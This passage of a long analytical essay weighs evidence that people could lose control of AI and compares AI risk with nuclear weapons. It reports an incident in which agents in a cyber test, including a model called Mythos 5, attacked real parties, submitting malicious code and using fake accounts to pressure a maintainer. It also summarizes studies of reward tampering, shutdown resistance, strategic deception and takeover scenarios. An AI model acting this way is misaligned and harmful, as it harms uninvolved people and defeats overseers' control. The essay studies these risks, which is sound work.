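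### Whether an interested warning can be true

People who fear a catastrophe can reply that someone may gain from a belief that is true. An insurance company benefits when its customers worry about fire, but the risk of fire is real. The company's interest is a reason to check its figures, especially if nobody else has seen them. That interest matters less once independent engineers have inspected the wiring. Similarly, an AI executive's word deserves some suspicion, but the result of an experiment that outsiders can repeat does not depend on the executive's motives.

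The same suspicion applies to people who deny the danger. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he wants the large AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". He gains if governments decide there is little to fear. Researchers who study present harms also compete for grants and attention. If an interest were enough to discredit a claim, hardly any claim in this debate would be credible. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are fairly even-handed, since they examine more enthusiasts than catastrophists. The charge of regulatory capture, that companies want rules that keep out their rivals, is also about motives and does not show how large the danger is.

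Scholars of existential risk also reply that governments cannot wait to observe a disaster that nobody could reverse. Oldenburg and Papyshev associate this argument with Allan Dafoe, among others. They would instead treat predictions of catastrophe as hypotheses to test. They hope that regulators can learn from smaller failures, as nuclear regulators did from Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. Analyzing manifestos cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on how AI systems behave and whether people can still correct them.

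## How strong the evidence is that people could lose control of AI

The argument for a sudden loss of control has four premises: AI systems become capable enough to overcome the people who run them, some of these systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, companies and governments use them widely, and when something goes wrong, people cannot correct it on the scale required. The argument fails if any premise is false, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

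The idea of instrumental convergence explains why unintended aims would be dangerous. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference. Even a system with a dull aim, such as raising a company's score on some measure, might therefore resist a shutdown. Researchers at MIRI draw the bleakest conclusion from this. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that superintelligent systems would very likely have goals, which would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such systems with methods like today's. They had far less evidence about the behavior of capable AI agents than was available by the end of 2026.

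### How capable the systems have become

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that nobody had yet observed any of the three phenomena that the catastrophic scenarios require: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, and misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi thought that sixty years without one should make people more skeptical.

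Two of El Louadi's charts support this less well than they seem to. One shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated expected performance from the growth in computing power, using a known formula, instead of plotting test results. The line would have looked smooth whatever had happened. The other chart compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100 percent. His observation that human researchers had conceived every major advance of the period was better evidence.

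The nonprofit METR tracks an AI model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

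These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models on automatically checked answers. This is somewhat reassuring, since taking power from people would presumably require political judgment. But hacking is also easy to check, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't, and it is among the skills that would matter most.

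The laboratories' own statements are relevant to El Louadi's claim about self-improvement. Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR, which had been studying Anthropic from the inside for a few months, found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

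Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so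 methods improve two to three times as fast only with four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor mattered twice as much, the same calculation would give about three to five times before adjusting for harder discoveries. Even that would be a large change from the situation El Louadi described.

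Acceleration caused by AI would still not be an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson treats the evidence as a reason to expect that AI could fully automate AI research much sooner, but as only moderately strong evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Each round of AI improving AI may need more computing power than the company has. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that such shortages would prevent any large speedup, though shortages could still slow progress later. El Louadi would therefore still be right that nobody has seen self-sustaining improvement, but he can no longer say that AI has not accelerated AI progress.

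### Aims that nobody intended

Developers train an AI model by rewarding it for results that score well on some measure. If the measure is flawed, training can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a programming agent rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A related failure, goal misgeneralization, can happen even when the measure is correct, because a model may learn a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the same behavior in training.

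In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered serious unintended behavior. It had given AI agents internet access, turned off some safeguards, and set them a cybersecurity challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, across several models, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

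The institute's researchers recreated the situation in simulations to test whether the model had thought it was an exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often described its targets as simulated in its written reasoning, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple mistake about the facts can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

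The incident only partly fits the premise about unintended aims. The model was trying to complete the challenge that the institute had set, but nobody intended the means it chose. Nothing in these reports shows that it had a hidden, long-term goal of its own, so El Louadi's third phenomenon, misalignment that is lethal and cannot be fixed, remains unobserved. But fake accounts set up to wear down a stranger don't fit well with his earlier description of AI models' known faults as ordinary statistical defects, or with his observation that models tend to be too deferential to people.

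Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. If training explains it, developers can reduce the problem with fairly normal methods, but if the models recognized the test, their good behavior is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

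### Wide use, and whether people could still correct it

Companies increasingly give AI agents long tasks without supervision, and Anthropic's researchers already seem to depend on AI for much of their work. Most other organizations change more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and they would have time to notice problems before handing over anything vital. This delay protects against some accidents, but it helps less if a laboratory uses a dangerous system internally to build that system's successor, because the system could have a great deal of influence before any hospital or ministry had bought it.

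There is some evidence that correction works. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the institute describes the activity as sustained. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would have been harder to stop. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models can copy themselves and reached opposite conclusions. Neither showed a model doing everything it would need to survive on its own, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

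Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a political reason why correction could fail. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on lectures in Toronto in which he said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing its power. Shutting down a widely used system would require public cooperation, which governments have struggled to secure in crises with much clearer causes.

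This argument is plausible, but nobody has observed the situation it describes. The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is now strong, and there are documented cases of unintended behavior. But there is very little evidence about whether people would fail to correct such behavior at scale.

### What the experiments can support

The most systematic attempt to grade the evidence is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026). The paper considers eight properties that would help an AI system escape control and examines 19 studies that tested for them. It concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

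Three of them independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If they rated a study insufficient on any of these questions, they called its evidence speculative. Of the rest, they counted studies rated mostly as needing caution as weak evidence, and those rated mostly reasonable as strong evidence. They then combined the studies of each property and checked how much stricter or more generous scoring would change the result.

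| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgment | Range under stricter and more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
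| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the training reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
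| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

One experiment shows why so many results are weak. Researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that determined their reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not eliminate the behavior. But it happened in less than 1 percent of attempts, and only after training that encouraged cheating. In a study of self-preservation, researchers threatened 16 models with shutdown. The scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so some of the models may have been treating it as a puzzle to solve.

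The only study with strong evidence found that models from 2025 failed tests of situational awareness, which counts against the danger. That result may be out of date, since the assessment covers only models available up to the middle of 2025. A year later, Mythos 5 could tell that it was in a test, though it wrongly concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the test. The AISI incident also took place on the live internet, which partly answers the complaint that experiments are too artificial.

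Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever safely get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For example, nobody could responsibly let a model escape to find out whether it would survive. They therefore want regulators to adjust the standard of evidence to the kind of risk. This is reasonable, but regulators who accept weaker evidence need some other way to tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

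The researchers want governments to invest steadily in testing, without dismissing the risk or becoming alarmed, and without taking resources from dangers that have stronger evidence behind them. They recommend tests that examine models' behavior and rely less on models' self-reports. They also want governments to support realistic test environments, independent evaluators and systems for reporting incidents after release. Three of the six researchers, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their method seems more likely to overstate the evidence than to understate it, because they favored influential studies, which tend to have striking results. They still found only weak support.

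### Assumptions in the academic literature

Experiments are a small part of what scholars have published on the subject. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed peer-reviewed papers about AI as an existential risk. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

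Bareis and colleagues complain that many of these papers draw bold conclusions from unsupported assumptions. Some define dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience and treat its arrival as a matter of time, without explaining how more computing would produce it. Others infer general intelligence from success at games and benchmarks. Hardly any discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, data centers and political decisions. Bareis and colleagues think this omission makes AI look like a force that grows by itself. They want policymakers to pay more attention to who owns the technology and how people use it now.

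Much of this is fair, since a paper that predicts runaway growth should explain where the chips will come from. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few skeptics in the sample, argued that progress would slow as hardware improvements became harder and research less productive. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that prediction so far, though they don't show how long the faster pace can last.

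The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to the main argument, which requires only that a system act effectively toward an aim. A chess program can beat its owner without feeling anything. Bareis and colleagues also reviewed a different literature from the one Uuk and colleagues assessed. Most experiments on deception and reward hacking appeared as preprints or company reports in 2024 and 2025, so a search of academic databases in September 2024 could hardly have found them. The review by Bareis and colleagues shows how poorly scholars had argued for the danger by then, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the danger exists. It is therefore a poor basis for their conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritize.

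### How people could lose control without any AI gaining it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people may lose control without a machine gaining it, whereas most of this debate assumes that control passes from one to the other. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people care about getting things such as food and shelter, and command over a machine matters mainly as a means to them.

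To stay in control, people must be able to set goals and change them. They must also be able to keep observing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their organization have to work toward roughly the same goals. AI could damage any of these conditions without having aims of its own.

If all of a country's supermarkets used AI to order food, the systems might react to one another's orders and produce shortages that no manager could trace. Officials would get misleading figures, intervene too late and make the shortages worse. They would have lost control of the food supply without any AI having gained it. Replacing one system with a better one might not help, because the failure arises from how the systems interact.

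This account does not depend on the most disputed premise, that an AI system would have unintended aims. It also covers the gradual loss of control that Uuk and colleagues left out of their assessment. But Chin and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has long existed. A government that cannot stop inflation, for example, has lost some control. The definition makes loss of control easier to demonstrate but less alarming in itself. To establish that it could be catastrophic, someone would have to show that AI could disrupt goals as basic as food or public order in many countries at once, for long enough that people could not recover.

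### How to read a probability without a precedent

Christiano began his November 2026 lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called the most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

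Christiano's reasons closely follow the premises. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In an interview summarized by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he said that better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no current method had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He also feared that China could steal a leading model, and that American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect those algorithms.

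Christiano has given estimates for several different events. In the interview he put the chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he puts the chance of an actual takeover in that time at about 10 percent. If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply about a 30 percent chance that people would lose control of it by the end of the year if it were built. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that his three-year figure assumes that the companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady 10 percent a year would give only about 27 percent over three years, so the risk would have to rise to about 25 percent in each of the second and third years to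 reach 50 percent.

These numbers measure how strongly a person believes something, not how often it happens, since there are no past AI takeovers to count. The same person may also give different figures for different purposes. Geoffrey Hinton has said he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent. Bareis and colleagues share Cremer and Kemp's objection to such figures, and add that they give authority to whoever produces them. One paper in their review suggests that a particular type of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, a thousandth of Hinton's higher figure.

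Small disagreements can produce large differences of this kind. One way to estimate the risk is to multiply the probabilities of the four premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Giving each premise 90 percent results in about 66 percent for the whole argument, while giving each 50 percent results in about 6 percent. This method also leaves out any route to catastrophe that doesn't need all four premises, such as the food shortages above.

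New evidence may not lead people to agree either. Suppose two people agree that the AISI incident was three times as likely if the world is heading for a loss of control as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should triple their earlier odds of a loss of control. Someone who started at 2 percent moves to about 6 percent, and someone who started at 30 percent moves to about 56 percent. They reasoned the same way from the same event but still disagree about whether a loss of control is likely.

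It is therefore more useful to ask which policies depend on the probability of losing control. Incident reporting and independent testing are cheap enough that a government could justify them at 1 percent as easily as at 50. Halting the development of more capable AI would cause large losses, some of them to people who need new medicines, so governments would need to know roughly how likely a loss of control is before they could judge whether a halt was worth it. The evidence as of 2026 does not yet support an estimate that most experts would accept.

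## Whether the danger resembles nuclear war

There is no agreed estimate of the risk from AI, so people often judge it by comparison with nuclear war, which they understand better. The comparison combines three separate questions: whether the harm could be as great, whether it would come about in a similar way, and whether similar institutions would help to prevent it. The answers may differ. A large asteroid could kill as many people as a nuclear war, but nobody could launch it by mistake, and arms inspectors could not prevent it from hitting. Similarly, someone who thinks AI could kill billions may still think that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is a poor model for controlling AI.

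### Whether the harm could be as great

A month after the 2023 statement on extinction, Chatham House, a London research institute, published *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. In it, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected that nuclear weapons had posed a "known, quantifiable" danger from early on, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. They accepted that relying too heavily on AI could leave vital infrastructure vulnerable, but did not think this would be catastrophic for the species.

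The contrast was fair but slightly overstated. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city, but nobody has observed a nuclear war that threatened all of humanity, so researchers have to rely on models for that too. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, which is a very strong claim because even a much larger war might leave survivors. There is more evidence about AI now than in 2023, including cases of agents attacking real targets, but none of it is comparable to Hiroshima.

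The years just before Hiroshima may be a closer match. By the start of the Second World War, physicists knew that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible, and Leó Szilárd was urging his colleagues to keep their research on fission secret. They had only theory to go on, since no bomb had yet destroyed a city, but they were right. That doesn't show that today's warnings are right, because people forget the scientists whose fears came to nothing.

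CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from a security research center at Stanford, proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Blast and fire kill suddenly, whereas nuclear winter would spread through the climate and the food supply in ways that are hard to predict. The essay describes AI as a similar disruption to global systems and identifies disinformation, polarization and fake media as its beginnings. This comparison fits a gradual loss of control much better than sudden destruction does. However, famine in a nuclear winter could kill far more people than the bombs. Online disinformation is nowhere near that scale, so it resembles nuclear winter only in how the harm spreads.

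### Whether it would come about in a similar way

Scholars have compared the two technologies property by property, notably Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*. The main contrasts are these:

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | A few governments | Mostly private companies, in several countries |
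| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity | Nearly every part of the economy |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make at present |
| How others detect a violation | Materials leave measurable traces, and tests are hard to hide | Chips leave no such traces, and model files are easy to copy |
| Whether deterrence works | The threat of retaliation can prevent an attack | Threats may prevent deliberate acts, but not accidents |
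| Value of having more | Levels off once a state can reliably strike back | No obvious limit |
| What people know of the harm | Two destroyed cities, many tests and climate models | Minor incidents, experiments and theory |

Deterrence is probably the most important difference. A nuclear war starts when somebody with authority orders a launch, perhaps because of a false alarm, and another government can influence that decision by threatening to strike back. Loss of control could happen without any such decision, for example if a company trained a system that it believed to be safe. No threat can deter an outcome that nobody chose, but a threat might still deter the company's government from letting it take the risk, which is the idea behind deterrence by sabotage.

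Zaidi and Dafoe add that accidents are probably easier to manage with nuclear weapons than with AI, because a bomb is not a complex system that adapts. Unlike a warhead, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), write that AI regulators know less about the danger they face than nuclear regulators do. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not where it is, so they look for hidden weapons programs. AI regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" of what the dangers are and where they will appear, so an inspector would not know what to look for.

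Su and Jia also question why the two technologies seem alike. People call both disruptive because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. But a whale and a giraffe are both unusual mammals, and knowing how to keep one is little help in keeping the other. This is a good answer to the claim that AI needs nuclear-style controls because it is equally revolutionary, but it does not affect the narrower claim that either technology could kill a great many people.

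Su and Jia are just as wary of treating the United States and China as the superpowers of a new Cold War. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, unlike the American and Soviet economies, and many other countries are involved in AI. Su and Jia work in Shanghai, and their argument suits a country that cannot freely buy American chips. But American scholars have reached similar conclusions about nuclear-style controls.

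### Whether similar institutions would help

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear materials to countries that want power stations but refuse those that want bombs. This works only if outsiders cannot get the materials elsewhere.

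Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this bottleneck to be temporary. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with each chip. Export controls can therefore give governments more time to respond, but governments still have to decide how to use it.

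Horowitz and Kahn's other main argument is that possessing even one old warhead changes a country's position in the world, while an old AI model is merely worse than a new one. Non-proliferation therefore has a clear threshold to enforce that AI policy lacks. They concede that superintelligence, if anyone could build it, might give its owner a lasting advantage. This concession is considerable because many people who propose nuclear-style controls have superintelligence in mind. The argument is strong against attempts to ration ordinary AI, but weaker against attempts to supervise a few very advanced projects.

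Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis had earlier suggested releasing AI products in stages, with audits, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. They also wanted an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

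Klyman and Piliero propose limiting how states behave rather than what technology they have. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers and required advance notice of some of them, without limiting either navy's ships. A similar agreement on AI could require governments to notify one another when a large training run begins or when something goes badly wrong. Rules of conduct work better against deliberate acts than against accidents, though advance notice would help with both.

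The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this debate oversimplifies nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero say that hard lines separate peaceful nuclear technology from military uses and that AI has no such lines. Röhrlich replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line is. Diplomats had to negotiate it, and they adopted the rules that states would accept rather than the most secure ones. Governments could presumably negotiate a line for AI too, perhaps based on computing power. Violations would be harder to detect, though, because a better algorithm leaves no physical evidence like the tiny traces of material that can reveal a secret nuclear program to IAEA inspectors.

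An exact copy of the IAEA would also inspect the wrong countries, since its safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. If the danger is loss of control, inspectors would most need access to the United States and China.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Most of these critics treat the nuclear system as a template and find that it does not fit. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many use that history as something other than a template. Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

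Works on the early development of nuclear weapons mostly study the 1930s and 1940s. Toby Ord, for example, examined how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. He concluded that researchers should not leave AI safety until just before powerful systems arrive. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and little time would remain for safety research. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and then use part of it for safety research.

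The works on international security borrow concepts such as deterrence and the arms race, though most agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon. One team combined a nuclear security dilemma and a patent race in a single model and found that investing in safety can increase overall risk, because developers then feel able to deploy less mature systems sooner.

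Scholars of institutions and agreements discuss the IAEA most often, usually to stress its limits, and their main worry is verification. Mauricio Baker, more hopeful than most, argues that governments could reduce the verification problem to a level they have already handled with nuclear weapons if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Works on domestic regulation are newer and more optimistic. Some propose requiring developers to show beforehand that certain risks are below a fixed limit, as modern regulators do for nuclear power stations.

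Hatz concludes that the comparison is valuable even though the technologies are very different. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps identify policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. This conclusion is sensible, but Hatz's method made it more likely. The review excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, probably including some by the analogy's harshest critics. And if every similarity and every difference counts as a lesson, the comparison will seem valuable whatever the review finds. A difference is informative only if someone has first worked out why the nuclear policy succeeded.

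Su and Jia think comparing AI with nuclear weapons encourages governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, and so to favor secrecy over open research. They also suspect that some American hawks make the comparison for that reason.

### The attempt to control the atom

The warning scholars cite most often is the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control. The abstract of Sears's dissertation, included in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, dates the attempt from 1942 to 1946, so it began before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt about an arms race. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that only international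 agreements could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year later than they had forecast.

The most carefully designed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely the work of J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a global authority would have managed every part of the nuclear fuel cycle relevant to weapons, leaving only peaceful applications under national control. This would have made violations easier to recognize, because any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, whatever its purpose.

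Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version there on June 14, 1946. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) quotes him opening with the statement that the delegates had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". His version added punishments that no great power could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons before setting up controls. Neither side would take the first risk, and Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* records that the Soviet Union refused to accept the commission's majority reports in both 1946 and 1947.

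Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control, so Baruch was presenting a plan his own government hardly believed in.

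Sears saw this as a victory for national securitization, and his three variables fit the case fairly well. The distribution of power was unstable because the American monopoly was bound to end. The scientists who wanted international control had too little influence at home, and political leaders did not fully share their fears.

Other explanations also fit. Uchaev and Kvartalnov based their finding about "eternalized" threats partly on the same discussions. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A single case with so many sufficient causes cannot show which mattered most.

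Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not think an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has this weakness, since it would come only once American victory was clear. Baruch at least made his offer before the Cold War had fully set in.

The nuclear case also suggests that timing matters. The shock of the bomb briefly led even hard-headed officials to consider giving up a national monopoly, although Zaidi and Dafoe found that some of this support was cynical. AI has caused no comparable shock. When such a moment passes, another may not come for a long time. The Moscow agreements of May 1972 set limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons nearly 26 years after Baruch presented his plan. By then both countries had built their defenses around those weapons.

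The 1940s are a poor guide in other ways. Only the United States had the bomb, so it could offer to surrender it, whereas no government has a monopoly on AI to give up. The great powers also know more about one another now, and the leading countries in AI are closer to equal than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If so, a close race in AI might eventually make agreement easier. But in the model that combined nuclear and patent races, closely matched rivals were especially dangerous, so the countries would have to get through a dangerous period first.

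### AI as a cause of nuclear war

AI could also make an actual nuclear war more likely. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, will soon reach that threshold, because of their cost and the limits on how many can be produced. They consider the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons much more dangerous.

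Many people fear that an AI system will decide to launch nuclear weapons, and in a 2026 study at King's College London, language models used them in 95 percent of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues, however, that no government is likely to give a model that choice, because there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, enemies might manipulate its inputs, and political leaders don't willingly hand over the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. This is reassuring about launch orders, but less so about the risk that analysts will come to trust an AI system's account of what an enemy is doing.

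The article identifies three more likely routes to war, one of which is the arms race. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 percent of the American total of 3,700, but few leaders would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that AI's value increases incrementally, but if leaders believe second place means defeat, they will act on that belief.

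The danger could also come from miscalculation. Governments can count an enemy's ships and missiles, but they can't easily measure its AI and may overestimate it. Americans overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States.

The remaining route is that AI could leave leaders less time to respond to an attack. It helps some new missiles maneuver around sensors and defenses, so the target country detects them later. Leaders who once had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response might have fewer than ten. People under that much pressure tend to seize on the first idea anyone suggests. Some of the most dangerous proposals of the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, before advisers had time to argue against them.

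None of this requires AI to have aims of its own or to escape human control. A person who finds those ideas far-fetched can still worry about a president with eight minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Governments have found this danger easier to discuss than loss of control. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war, and American law now calls for a human to take part in the decision. But arms racing, miscalculation and shorter warning times could still lead to war even if a human gives the order.

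## Whether the danger resembles a pandemic

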